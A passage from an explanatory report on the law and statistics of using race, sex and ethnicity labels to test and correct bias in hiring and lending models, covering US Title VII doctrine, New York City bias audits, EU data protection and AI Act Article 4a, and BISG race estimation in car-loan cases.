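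*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how the two duties can conflict. New Haven, Connecticut, gave 77 firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant. Of the White candidates, 25 of 43 passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The impact ratio for Black candidates was 6/19 divided by 25/43, or about 0.54, far below four-fifths. The ten candidates who scored high enough to be eligible for the vacant posts were all White. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. A group of firefighters who had done well then sued for disparate treatment.

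The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. An employer may discard test results because of race only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A statistical gap alone is not enough, because a job-related test can be lawful despite the gap. The majority added that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Much of the legal argument about hiring models concerns whether a technique is more like designing a fair test or discarding results because of race.

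### Group-specific cut-offs

Interviewing men who score above 60 and women who score above 55 is almost exactly what the 1991 Act forbids. The general ban on disparate treatment would still apply even if a court accepted that a program that ranks CVs is not an "employment related test". An employer could argue this on the grounds that nobody sits an exam, but the argument would exempt a score that is used in the same way as an exam result.

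Affirmative action has been the better defence. In 1979 and 1987 the Supreme Court allowed employers to prefer members of under-represented groups under limited voluntary plans, and it has not overruled those decisions. But the Office of Legal Counsel argues that later rulings have undercut them, and the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. An employer that set separate cut-offs today would be relying on precedents that predate the 1991 ban and so do not address it.

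### Labels used only in training

When a developer uses labels only in training, the finished model applies one formula to everyone. Supporters can argue that this is the kind of advance design *Ricci* permits, because the employer isn't taking away a result that an applicant has already earned. The law professor Pauline Kim defended a version of this view in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), arguing that taking race into account to remove bias from a model is not automatically disparate treatment.

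The opposing argument is that if a developer changed the formula's weights in order to hire more Black applicants, race influenced every later decision, even though race is never an input to the model. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a broad version of this position, holding that even neutral actions are intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance. It cites a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting rights and a dissent from the Court's refusal to hear another case, but no Supreme Court ruling on how employers train models.

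Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, question whether training-only use achieves what its supporters want. They begin with the case in which the other features reveal group membership completely. If a function g can compute a person's group z from the features x, then any model that uses the group directly can be rewritten without it:

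f(x, z) = f(x, g(x))

The model on the right has no field for sex, but it can make exactly the same decisions as a model with separate cut-offs for men and women. Lipton and colleagues conclude that a court should find it no less suspect.

Real features usually reveal group membership only in part, which creates a different problem. To illustrate it, Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 hiring records in which past employers had hired on work experience alone. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, so employers had hired men much more often. The records also included hair length. Women had longer hair on average, but hair length had played no part in hiring. The researchers then applied a published training method designed to equalize hiring rates without using sex as an input at decision time.

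The method succeeded by its own measure, bringing women's hiring rate to about 105% of men's, but it did this by rewarding long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old rule would have hired, because their hair was short. It also hired some long-haired men with too little experience.

The researchers found the same pattern without hair length, a deliberately silly feature that a sensible employer would delete. They used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created artificial discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The features other than sex, such as country and field of interest, predicted sex only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59. Even so, the training method changed 43 applicants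 in the test data from accepted to rejected, including five women whose other features resembled those of men.

### Why separate cut-offs do better on paper

Lipton and colleagues also proved that, for a given gap in selection rates, separate cut-offs for each group are at least as accurate as any model without access to group membership. If an applicant has a probability p of being a good hire, reversing the most accurate decision about that person lowers the decision's expected accuracy by |2p − 1|. The loss is 0.04 at p = 0.52 and 0.60 at p = 0.80. The most accurate way to narrow a gap that favours men is to accept the strongest rejected women and reject the weakest accepted men. An employer that knows each applicant's sex can do this. A model without that information has to favour people who resemble women, so it will sometimes reverse decisions that reduce accuracy more than necessary.

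In the admissions data, ordinary training produced an admission rate for women equal to 71.4% of the rate for men. The training-only method could raise this ratio to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and could raise it to about 100% while reducing accuracy by less than 1%.

The researchers compared the two approaches on five public datasets, holding accuracy at the training-only method's level. Separate cut-offs brought the ratio to about 100% on four of them. On the fifth, an income dataset, the ratio was 52.9% with separate cut-offs, 29% with the training-only method and 31% with ordinary training. The experiments used one implementation of one training-only method, so the differences may be larger or smaller with others. The theorem is more general, but it assumes that the developer knows the true probabilities.

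The larger difficulty for an employer is that the 1991 Act most clearly forbids the more accurate option. The findings are a strong argument for changing the law if one accepts the goal of equal selection rates. Training with labels may still be worthwhile under the present law, since a somewhat unfair correction may be better than none. The findings could also help a rejected applicant in court. A plaintiff who obtained both the ordinary model and the corrected one could run the same application through each and show that they lost the job because of the correction.

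Lipton later extended the criticism in a co-written paper, *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which considers how people respond to such a system. A corrected admissions model may favour applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. The model then penalises a woman who wants to study machine learning, and it may reinforce the division that made the correction seem necessary. The objection is weaker if developers restrict the model to features relevant to the job, although these can also differ between men and women.

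### Labels used to compare finished models

The third technique keeps labels out of training. For example, an employer has two CV-screening models that predict job performance equally well. On last year's applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.72 with model A and 0.88 with model B. The employer chooses B before using either model on new applicants.

This fits *Ricci*'s allowance for advance design better than the other techniques do. No individual's race affects any score, and because the employer gives up no accuracy, the choice is less likely to look like a racial preference. But an employer that ran A on this month's applicants, disliked the racial composition of the shortlist and then ran B on the same people would come much closer to what New Haven did. Repeated comparison also makes choosing a model harder to distinguish from training one, as it does for lenders.

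Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, plaintiffs can win a disparate-impact case only if they identify an alternative that works equally well and has a smaller impact. On that reading, an employer's refusal to adopt the alternative suggests that its stated reasons are a pretext. Model B is such an alternative, so refusing it is risky. But if the employer chooses B because of its impact ratio, the opinion's passage on racial balance suggests that it has discriminated against White applicants. The opinion does not resolve this conflict. The employer's most defensible course is probably to document that B predicts performance at least as well as A, and to look for flaws in A, such as a poorly measured input, that would justify replacing it anyway.

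### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires employers to publish the comparison that the Uniform Guidelines only require them to keep on file. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

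Take an invented audit of a tool that decides who advances to an interview:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 42 | 21% | 0.70 |
| Race unknown | 300 | 60 | Not calculated | Not calculated |

The ratio for Black applicants is 21/30, or 0.70. That would fall short of the four-fifths benchmark, but the city law sets no minimum, so the employer may keep using the tool after publishing the figure, subject to federal and state discrimination law.

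The summary must state how many people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. In this example, leaving them out could greatly affect the result. Suppose that 100 of the 300 unlabelled applicants are Black and 200 are White. If all 60 who advanced were White, the selection rates with everyone included would be 14% for Black applicants and 30% for White applicants, and the ratio would drop to 0.47. If 40 of the 60 were Black, the rates would be 27% and 23%, so White applicants would have the lower rate.

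In its guidance, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, bars auditors from using inferred or imputed demographic data. They therefore may not fill in missing answers by estimating race from names and addresses, as lenders do with BISG. When an employer lacks enough real data, the auditor may use test data but must explain where it came from. The rule prevents errors in estimated labels from distorting the published ratios, but it does not correct the error from missing answers. An audit would be more informative if it reported both a ratio for applicants whose demographics are known and a range for all applicants.

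When a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. But an employer that interviews only the top 5% could have equal shares above the median and still interview very few members of one group.

Compliance appears to be low, though the design of the law makes it hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion, and the city defines this narrowly, so the other employers were not necessarily breaking it. An employer can decide that its tool falls outside the definition, and an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether that decision was correct.

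The New York State Comptroller's office criticized the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had also relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in two years. Applicants often cannot tell that a tool assessed them, which makes it hard for them to complain.

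### Disparate impact after the Justice Department's opinion

Executive Order 14281 had already led federal agencies to stop pursuing most disparate-impact cases. The June 2026 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel goes further by reinterpreting Title VII. It would treat selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. The office objects in particular to the Uniform Guidelines' validation rules, which list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates test scores with job performance. Plaintiffs would also have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity. In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

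The choice of standard matters a great deal for hiring models because a vendor may train one to imitate a company's past hiring decisions without checking whether its scores predict good work. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose model had an adverse impact would need evidence that the scores do predict good work. Under the opinion, a plausible connection to the job could be enough. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) argues for the stricter test and points out that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot adequately explain.

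Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson dispute the opinion's legal basis in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that Title VII does not require racial proportionality, and that the Office of Legal Counsel offers no evidence that disparate-impact doctrine forces employers to discriminate. Their statutory argument is strong, since Congress expressly wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The constitutional question is more open, because the Supreme Court declined to decide in *Ricci* whether fear of disparate-impact liability could ever justify discriminatory treatment under the Constitution.

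The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that it leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders regard the opinion as a risk to employers. An employer that stopped testing its models because of the opinion could still lose a lawsuit brought by a rejected applicant.

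States have meanwhile added their own rules. California's regulations on automated hiring systems, in effect since October 2025, require employers to keep the data from these systems for four years. They also make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intend it. It also bans using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected attributes. New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, adopted in December 2025, covers employment as well as lending.

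These rules give employers new reasons to collect demographic labels but cannot authorize separate cut-offs for different groups, because Title VII overrides any state law that permits what it forbids. An Illinois employer that finds a gap in its model's results can drop an input, validate the score or switch to another model. It must then be able to explain the change to federal officials who may consider an attempt to narrow the gap to be discrimination itself.

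## European data protection: sensitive data and the bias-testing exception of 2026

US employers keep records of their applicants' race and sex, and the legal argument is about how they may use them, whereas European employers usually have no record of ethnicity. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since May 2018 and restricts the recording of ethnicity, whatever the purpose. EU law also forbids indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact. A neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way of pursuing a legitimate aim. An employer is liable even if it did not know that its model had this effect.

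### What Article 9 bans

Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data. Processing means almost anything an organization can do with data, including collecting, storing and analysing it. The special categories are data "revealing" a person's race or ethnicity, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, or union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

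This list only partly matches the grounds on which EU directives forbid discrimination:

| Characteristic | Do the directives forbid discrimination? | Does Article 9 restrict the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, religion or belief, disability, sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Sex, age | Yes | No |
| Political opinions, trade union membership, genetic and biometric data | No | Yes |

Unlike a US car lender, a European bank can therefore use its ordinary records to measure its approval gap between men and women, as long as it follows the GDPR's general rules. The ban applies if the bank wants to use data on ethnicity.

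The ban was partly meant to prevent discrimination. As early as 1973, the Council of Europe advised against recording information that might lead to it. But the ban depends on the type of data, not the purpose, so it applies both to a company that wants to reject members of a minority and to one that wants to check whether its model does so. Other countries define sensitive data differently. In Canada, for example, sensitivity can depend on the context, according to CIPL (2025), a think tank on information policy.

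### Why consent and public interest rarely help

Article 9(2) lists exceptions. In a 2023 paper, Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that in most circumstances none of them allowed an organization to use special category data to test an AI system for discrimination. Van Bekkum (2026) reprints the paper in *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence*.

Explicit consent is valid only if people give it freely. A job applicant may suspect that refusing to state their ethnicity will count against them, and consent given under that pressure is invalid. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities cooperate, considers it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of current or future staff. An employer could instead ask rejected applicants after filling the post, when refusing can no longer affect their chances. But if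 many of them decline, the answers may be unrepresentative, as in a lender's self-test. Consent is more promising where the organization has no such power over the people it asks.

The exception for legal claims requires a concrete dispute, so a company cannot use it to collect data about thousands of people in case one of them sues. Preventing discrimination probably counts as a substantial public interest, but the exception for such interests applies only if an EU or national law authorizes the processing. A company cannot simply declare its own audit to be in the public interest. The exceptions for employment law and for research and statistics have similar requirements.

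In 2023 van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no EU country that had passed such a law for testing AI systems. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency foresaw the problem while the GDPR was still a draft and suggested stating explicitly that organizations may collect sensitive data to combat discrimination, but lawmakers did not adopt the suggestion. Some scholars of discrimination law call it a myth that data protection law is an obstacle to collecting such data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found no detailed argument for that view, and the wording of the public interest exception counts against it.

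### Labels that someone infers

On 1 August 2022, in case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the Article 9 ban also covers data that can indirectly reveal a sensitive trait. A company therefore generally cannot avoid the ban by leaving ethnicity off its forms and estimating it from applicants' names. The case itself did not involve algorithms. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and the state's ethics commission published much of each declaration online. One director refused to file. The declarations included the name of the person's spouse or partner, which is not on the Article 9 list but may allow a reader to deduce the director's sexual orientation.

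The Court held that publishing such names counts as processing special category data. It pointed to the word "revealing" and to the law's aim of giving people a high level of protection, and concluded that the ban covers information a reader can work out by comparison or deduction. Two later judgments went further. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court said it does not matter whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company meant to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online pharmacy orders as health data even though customers might have been buying the medicines for someone else.

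A bank that calculates an 80% probability that an applicant is of Turkish origin has therefore very likely created special category data, even though the figure is only an estimate. US lenders use estimated labels because they are not allowed to ask for real ones, but in the EU both kinds need an exception.

It is less clear how far the ruling reaches. If data were sensitive whenever someone could deduce a sensitive trait from it, almost every customer file would qualify, because almost all contain surnames and postcodes. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) raised this problem before the GDPR applied. If the rules on sensitive data in automated decisions also cover variables correlated with it, removing them all could leave a predictor virtually useless, and finding them all in a large dataset may be impossible. Treating a surname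 as ordinary data until somebody uses it to infer ethnicity would be workable, but this approach is hard to reconcile with the Lithuanian case, because the ethics commission had drawn no inferences of its own.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The EU passed the missing law as part of its AI Act of 2024. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and testing datasets for biases and to take measures against them. Providers are organizations that develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into use under their own name. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit and education. Article 10(5) allowed these providers to process special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct such biases.

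Soon after the exception was adopted, van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, pointed out that it was narrow because it did not cover deployers, the organizations that use a system somebody else has built. If a Greek company developed a recruitment tool and rented it to a Dutch employer, the Greek company could use ethnicity data but would know little about Dutch applicants, while the employer would know the applicants but could not use the data.

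The exception also covered only high-risk systems. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told Breeze, a Dutch dating app, that it could and should change its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not high-risk, so Breeze could not have used Article 10(5) to check whether a change had worked. The exception was also limited to biases in datasets, whereas Breeze's problem may have come from its matching algorithm or the make-up of its users.

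In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider exception as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deleted Article 10(5), inserted a new Article 4a and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The same package postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools. The permission to use sensitive data was not postponed because, according to the preamble, providers should be able to start looking for bias before the duty to do so applies.

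### The six conditions

Article 4a(1) restates the permission for providers of high-risk systems to process special category data "exceptionally", to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must meet six conditions in addition to the GDPR's requirements.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| (a) No adequate substitute | Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, cannot do the job effectively |
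| (b) Technical protection | Limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security such as replacing names with codes |
| (c) Controlled access | Only authorized people, bound to confidentiality, can see the data, and the organization documents their access |
| (d) No sharing | No other party receives the data or gains access to it |
| (e) Deletion | The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first |
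| (f) Written reasons | The organization's records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not do |

A Dutch case that van Bekkum adapts shows how condition (a) might work. A government agency pays higher grants to students who live away from home, and it uses a risk model to select possible fraudsters for investigation. The model uses only a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. To find out whether these factors disadvantage an ethnic group, the agency could try public statistics on ethnicity by postcode. But these statistics describe everyone in the area, and grant recipients may differ from their neighbours, so the agency would have a good argument that it needs the students' own data.

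Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. To generate a realistic set, a developer first needs a sample of real sensitive data. Van Bekkum suggests that a provider may need the exception to use that sample, even if it runs all its later tests on artificial records.

The words "strictly necessary" limit the exception further. In data protection cases, the Court of Justice has rejected measures when a less intrusive one would also have been effective. A provider that could detect a gap with the ethnicity of 2,000 applicants should therefore not collect it for 200,000. It also has to decide in advance which biases it is looking for and how it will use the data to remove them. This is demanding because neither the AI Act nor discrimination law specifies how large a statistical gap must be to count as a problem.

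Read literally, condition (d) stops a provider from giving labelled records to an independent auditor, although the provider could argue that a contractor working under its instructions is not another party. The condition does not appear to stop a national statistics office from supplying anonymized data that it already holds lawfully. Encrypted computation might let two organizations calculate a gap between groups without either seeing the other's records.

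Condition (e) makes repeated testing harder. A company that corrects a bias in March must delete the labels, and if it retrains the model in September, it may have to collect them again. US lenders, by contrast, must keep self-test records. In van Bekkum's reading of the 2024 text, lawmakers left out continuous monitoring so that providers would not hold sensitive data throughout a system's life.

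Of the four uses of labels, Article 4a most clearly covers measuring a gap. Its term "correction" can reasonably include constraining training and choosing among finished models. Group-specific cut-offs fit the article badly, because the organization would keep needing new applicants' ethnicity and could never permanently delete the data. Such cut-offs would also usually amount to direct discrimination, which EU law permits only in narrow circumstances.

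### More users, but no duty to test

Article 4a(2) extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same six conditions. The bias they are looking for must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The preamble gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. Breeze and the Dutch employer with the Greek recruitment tool would now also have a legal way to test for bias.

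The employer still could not send its applicants' ethnicity to the Greek developer, who is the one able to retrain the model. It could probably report summary figures, such as shortlisting rates of 12% for one group and 20% for another, if the groups are large enough that nobody can identify individuals. The second paragraph may also be broader than the first. The first refers to the duty to examine datasets, while the second refers to possible biases in general, which would allow a deployer to test a model's actual decisions.

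The paragraph ends by stating that it creates no obligation to detect or correct bias. A company can therefore choose not to check whether its chatbot or pricing model treats minorities worse, though it remains liable under discrimination law if the model does.

This sentence also affects which legal ground an organization can use. Lifting the Article 9 ban is not enough, because the GDPR also requires one of the legal grounds in Article 6 for any use of personal data. Van Bekkum compared these grounds under the 2024 text and found that the most plausible was compliance with a legal obligation, namely the provider's duty to examine its datasets. Organizations that rely on Article 4a(2) have no such duty under the AI Act. Private companies will probably have to argue instead that they have a legitimate interest in preventing discrimination. The Court accepts the protection of fundamental rights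 as a legitimate interest, but people can object to processing on this ground. If many do, the remaining data may be as unrepresentative as data based on consent.

### The dispute over the exception

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius recall in *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* that they repeatedly changed their minds about an exception while writing the paper. One would decide that it was a good idea, sleep on it, and then call the other to say that the risks were too high.

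An exception would let companies, regulators and researchers find discrimination that they cannot otherwise see. But European courts treat storing sensitive data as an interference with privacy, even if nobody looks at it. Hackers can steal the data, companies can use bias testing as a pretext for collecting it, and a later government can use it in ways that nobody foresaw. Dutch population registers recorded religion, which helped the Nazi occupiers find Jewish residents. The two researchers also doubted whether methods for removing bias were mature enough to justify the risk. That doubt is a weaker argument against measuring bias, since an organization that finds a large gap can stop using a model without knowing how to repair it. The researchers left it to politicians to balance these interests. By 2025 van Bekkum was more favourable and praised Article 10(5) as one of the first attempts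 by any legislature to reconcile the rights to privacy and non-discrimination.

In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, issued in January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the Commission's proposed extension in principle. They reasoned that no list of high-risk systems can be complete, and that undetected bias may harm more people than the testing does. But they wanted to restore the wording "strictly necessary", which the Commission had replaced with "necessary". They also asked for examples, for the exception to be limited to sufficiently serious risks outside the high-risk category, and for clarity on whether the new rule was a permission or a duty.

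Lawmakers followed much of this advice. The final text requires strict necessity throughout, gives one example and rules out a duty. It does not state separately how serious a harm to fundamental rights must be, so a company could invoke a fairly minor one.

The European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions took a similar position in a joint statement of March 2026. The Dutch human rights institute forwarded the statement to the Dutch Senate (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2026). The networks generally endorsed the extension but asked for the existing safeguards to stay. They distinguished collecting data during development from collecting it afterwards to audit a system, and warned that the rule could make large-scale collection normal without doing much about bias.

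Digital rights and disability organizations were more critical. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine groups, including Amnesty International and Access Now, described the whole package as a rollback of safeguards. The European Disability Forum makes the most specific objections in EDF's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes*. It objects that organizations can use data about a person's disability without consent and decide for themselves whether they need the data. The Forum also fears that companies will use bias correction to obtain valuable data without paying for it, such as recordings of sign language or atypical speech.

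The point about consent is accurate, but requiring consent would bring back the unrepresentative samples that made the exception necessary. The objection to self-policing is stronger, because data protection authorities can inspect the written reasons under condition (f), but organizations do not need their approval before starting. The concern about data extraction is strongest when "correcting bias" means adding recordings of disabled people to the training data, because the company then gains a better product as well as a fairer one. Condition (b) limits reuse of the recordings, but Article 4a does not specify what happens to a model already trained on them.

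### Could a good label-free method make labels unlawful?

Condition (a) lets an organization use sensitive data only if other data cannot serve the same purpose effectively. Label-free methods aim to protect disadvantaged groups using only ordinary training data. One interpretation, which is not settled law, is that a label-free method that worked well would weaken the case for using labels, and a data protection authority could ask why the company had not tried it. Van Bekkum's account of strict necessity supports this interpretation, since it treats suitable methods that need no sensitive data as potentially less intrusive.

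The argument is stronger for correcting bias than for detecting it. Suppose training with ethnicity labels raises accuracy for the worst-served group from 70% to 82%, and a label-free method raises it to 81%. The company would struggle to justify using the labels in training for one percentage point. But an overall error rate does not reveal the group's accuracy, so the company may still need labels, perhaps for a smaller sample, to check the result. Some label-free methods also use labels to choose the final model, so they don't avoid the restriction.

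Estimated labels would not be a harmless substitute either, because after C-184/20 an estimate of an applicant's ethnicity is probably special category data itself. The census-based method of Ramineni and colleagues more plausibly counts as "other data" because it estimates the gap between groups without assigning anyone to one. But its estimate for any single model can be far off, so a provider could argue that the method is not effective.

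A company also has to explain why substitutes fail without yet having the labels it needs to test them. It could cite published experiments or try the methods on a public research dataset. Neither proves much about its own customers, and it is unclear how much evidence authorities will expect. If they expect little, condition (a) will rarely stop anyone. A very strict standard would push companies towards label-free methods whose results they cannot verify.

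### The United Kingdom and France

The UK had a broader exception before the AI Act. Its Data Protection Act 2018 uses the GDPR's public interest exception to allow equality monitoring. An organization may process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation when it needs the data to review whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, in order to promote or maintain that equality. The condition covers human decisions as well as AI and does not explicitly require organizations to rule out synthetic data first. The organization may not use the data for decisions about a particular person, and must stop processing someone's data if they object in writing. UK law thus lets organizations measure gaps between groups fairly freely but rules out group-specific cut-offs.

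France, by contrast, restricts the collection of ethnic data. Its constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. In 2007 the Constitutional Council struck down a provision that would have made it easier to collect ethnic data for research on discrimination. The Council held that such studies may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. Researchers therefore often rely on where people and their parents were born, and on their nationality at birth. These data identify the children of immigrants but not their grandchildren, who may face the same discrimination because of their names or appearance.

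EU regulations apply directly in France, so a French company can in principle invoke Article 4a. The Council's decision concerned studies of the population, and it is unclear whether the decision also restricts a company that tests its own model. Article 4a(2) only gives permission, so most French companies can avoid the question by not testing for ethnic bias.

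## Estimating race from names and addresses: car loans and tax audits

Lenders and tax agencies that do not record race still have names and addresses, which are strongly related to race in the United States. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. Health researchers developed the method, and lenders, regulators and Meta have since adopted it. *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes how the CFPB applied BISG to loans for which lenders are not allowed to ask about race.

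### From a surname to a probability

BISG starts with a Census Bureau list of 151,671 surnames, which gives the racial breakdown of the people who hold each one. This supplies P(r | s), the probability that someone with surname s belongs to group r. Bayes' rule then updates that probability with the area g where the person lives:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) / Σ over all groups r′ of [ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′, s) ]

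The term P(g | r, s) is the share of people with that race and surname who live in the area. The census tables behind BISG do not contain it, so the method substitutes P(g | r), the share of everyone in the group who lives there:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ over all groups r′ of [ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) ]

The substitution is valid only if, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to place of residence. That is doubtful for broad categories. People named Nguyen and people named Patel mostly count as Asian, but they often live in different places.

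The CFPB works through the example of someone named Smith who lives in California:

| Group | Share of all Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
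| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

The products add up to 8.06%, and 1.34 divided by 8.06 is 16.6%. The probability that this Smith is Black falls from 22% to 17% because relatively few Black Americans live in California.

The CFPB normally uses census block groups, which typically have between 600 and 3,000 residents, because a state is far too large for practical use. If Smith lived in a block group with 900 Black and 100 White adults, the same formula would give a 94% probability that Smith is Black. With 100 Black and 900 White adults, the probability would be 16%.

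### How accurate the estimates are

The CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applications, because mortgage lenders record race. It dropped about 12% of the 216,798 applications, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list. In the rest, BISG gave a randomly chosen Black applicant a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen non-Black applicant 95% of the time. The figure was 87% with surnames alone and 90% with addresses alone. BISG did much worse for American Indians, at 68%.

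Probabilities that rank people correctly can still add up to the wrong count. When the CFPB summed the probabilities, it got 14,262 Black applicants, 20% more than the 11,871 who had reported being Black. This is probably because the census covers all adults, and mortgage applicants are more often White than adults overall.

Some analysts instead classify a person as Black only if the estimated probability that they are Black is at least 80%. In the CFPB's data, this rule would have picked out 5,210 people, of whom 89% were Black, but it would have found only 39% of the Black applicants. The CFPB uses the probabilities directly to avoid missing so many people.

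### The Ally settlement

Ally Financial buys loan contracts from car dealers. It priced each contract according to the borrower's creditworthiness but let dealers mark up the interest rate. The CFPB and the Justice Department alleged that this policy led to discrimination against more than 235,000 African-American, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers between April 2011 and December 2013. In December 2013, Ally agreed to pay $80 million to those borrowers and an $18 million penalty, without admitting the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ally to Pay $98 Million to Settle Claims By CFPB, DOJ* (2013). Ally Financial (2013) responded that its process for evaluating contracts did not include race or ethnicity. The House Financial Services Committee's *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part III* lists later settlements with Honda's finance company ($24 million) and Fifth Third Bank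 ($18 million).

The agencies had no record of any borrower's race. Craig (2016), in *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race*, objected that they therefore could not know whom Ally had harmed and would contact many people outside the affected groups. The objection is strongest for the payments, because an analyst can estimate an average gap without knowing any individual's race, but someone has to decide which individuals to pay.

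The industry also disputed the size of the gap. The consultancy Charles River Associates tested BISG on mortgage data in 2014. According to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom, the study found that BISG with an 80% cut-off correctly identified African-Americans less than 25% of the time. This probably means that the cut-off missed more than three-quarters of African-Americans, not that most of the people it identified as African-American were misclassified. In the CFPB's own test, the same cut-off found 39% of them. Since the CFPB did not use a cut-off to estimate the gap, the figure is of little use in judging its results.

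Two other findings are harder to dismiss. According to the magazine, the study found that BISG inflated disparities in interest for African-Americans by 87%. NADA, the car dealers' association, cites a 41% overcount of African-Americans; the CFPB's own figure is also an overcount, of 20%. NADA also complained that the CFPB ignored legitimate reasons for price differences, such as a discount to match a competitor. F&I and Showroom's *CFPB Officials Acknowledge Issues With Proxy Methodology, American Banker Reports* (2015) describes internal documents in which CFPB officials repeatedly acknowledged that the method may overestimate disparities.

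*Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018), an independent study, compared several methods on mortgage data and found that BISG predicted reported race best. But BISG may still be too inaccurate for calculating damages.

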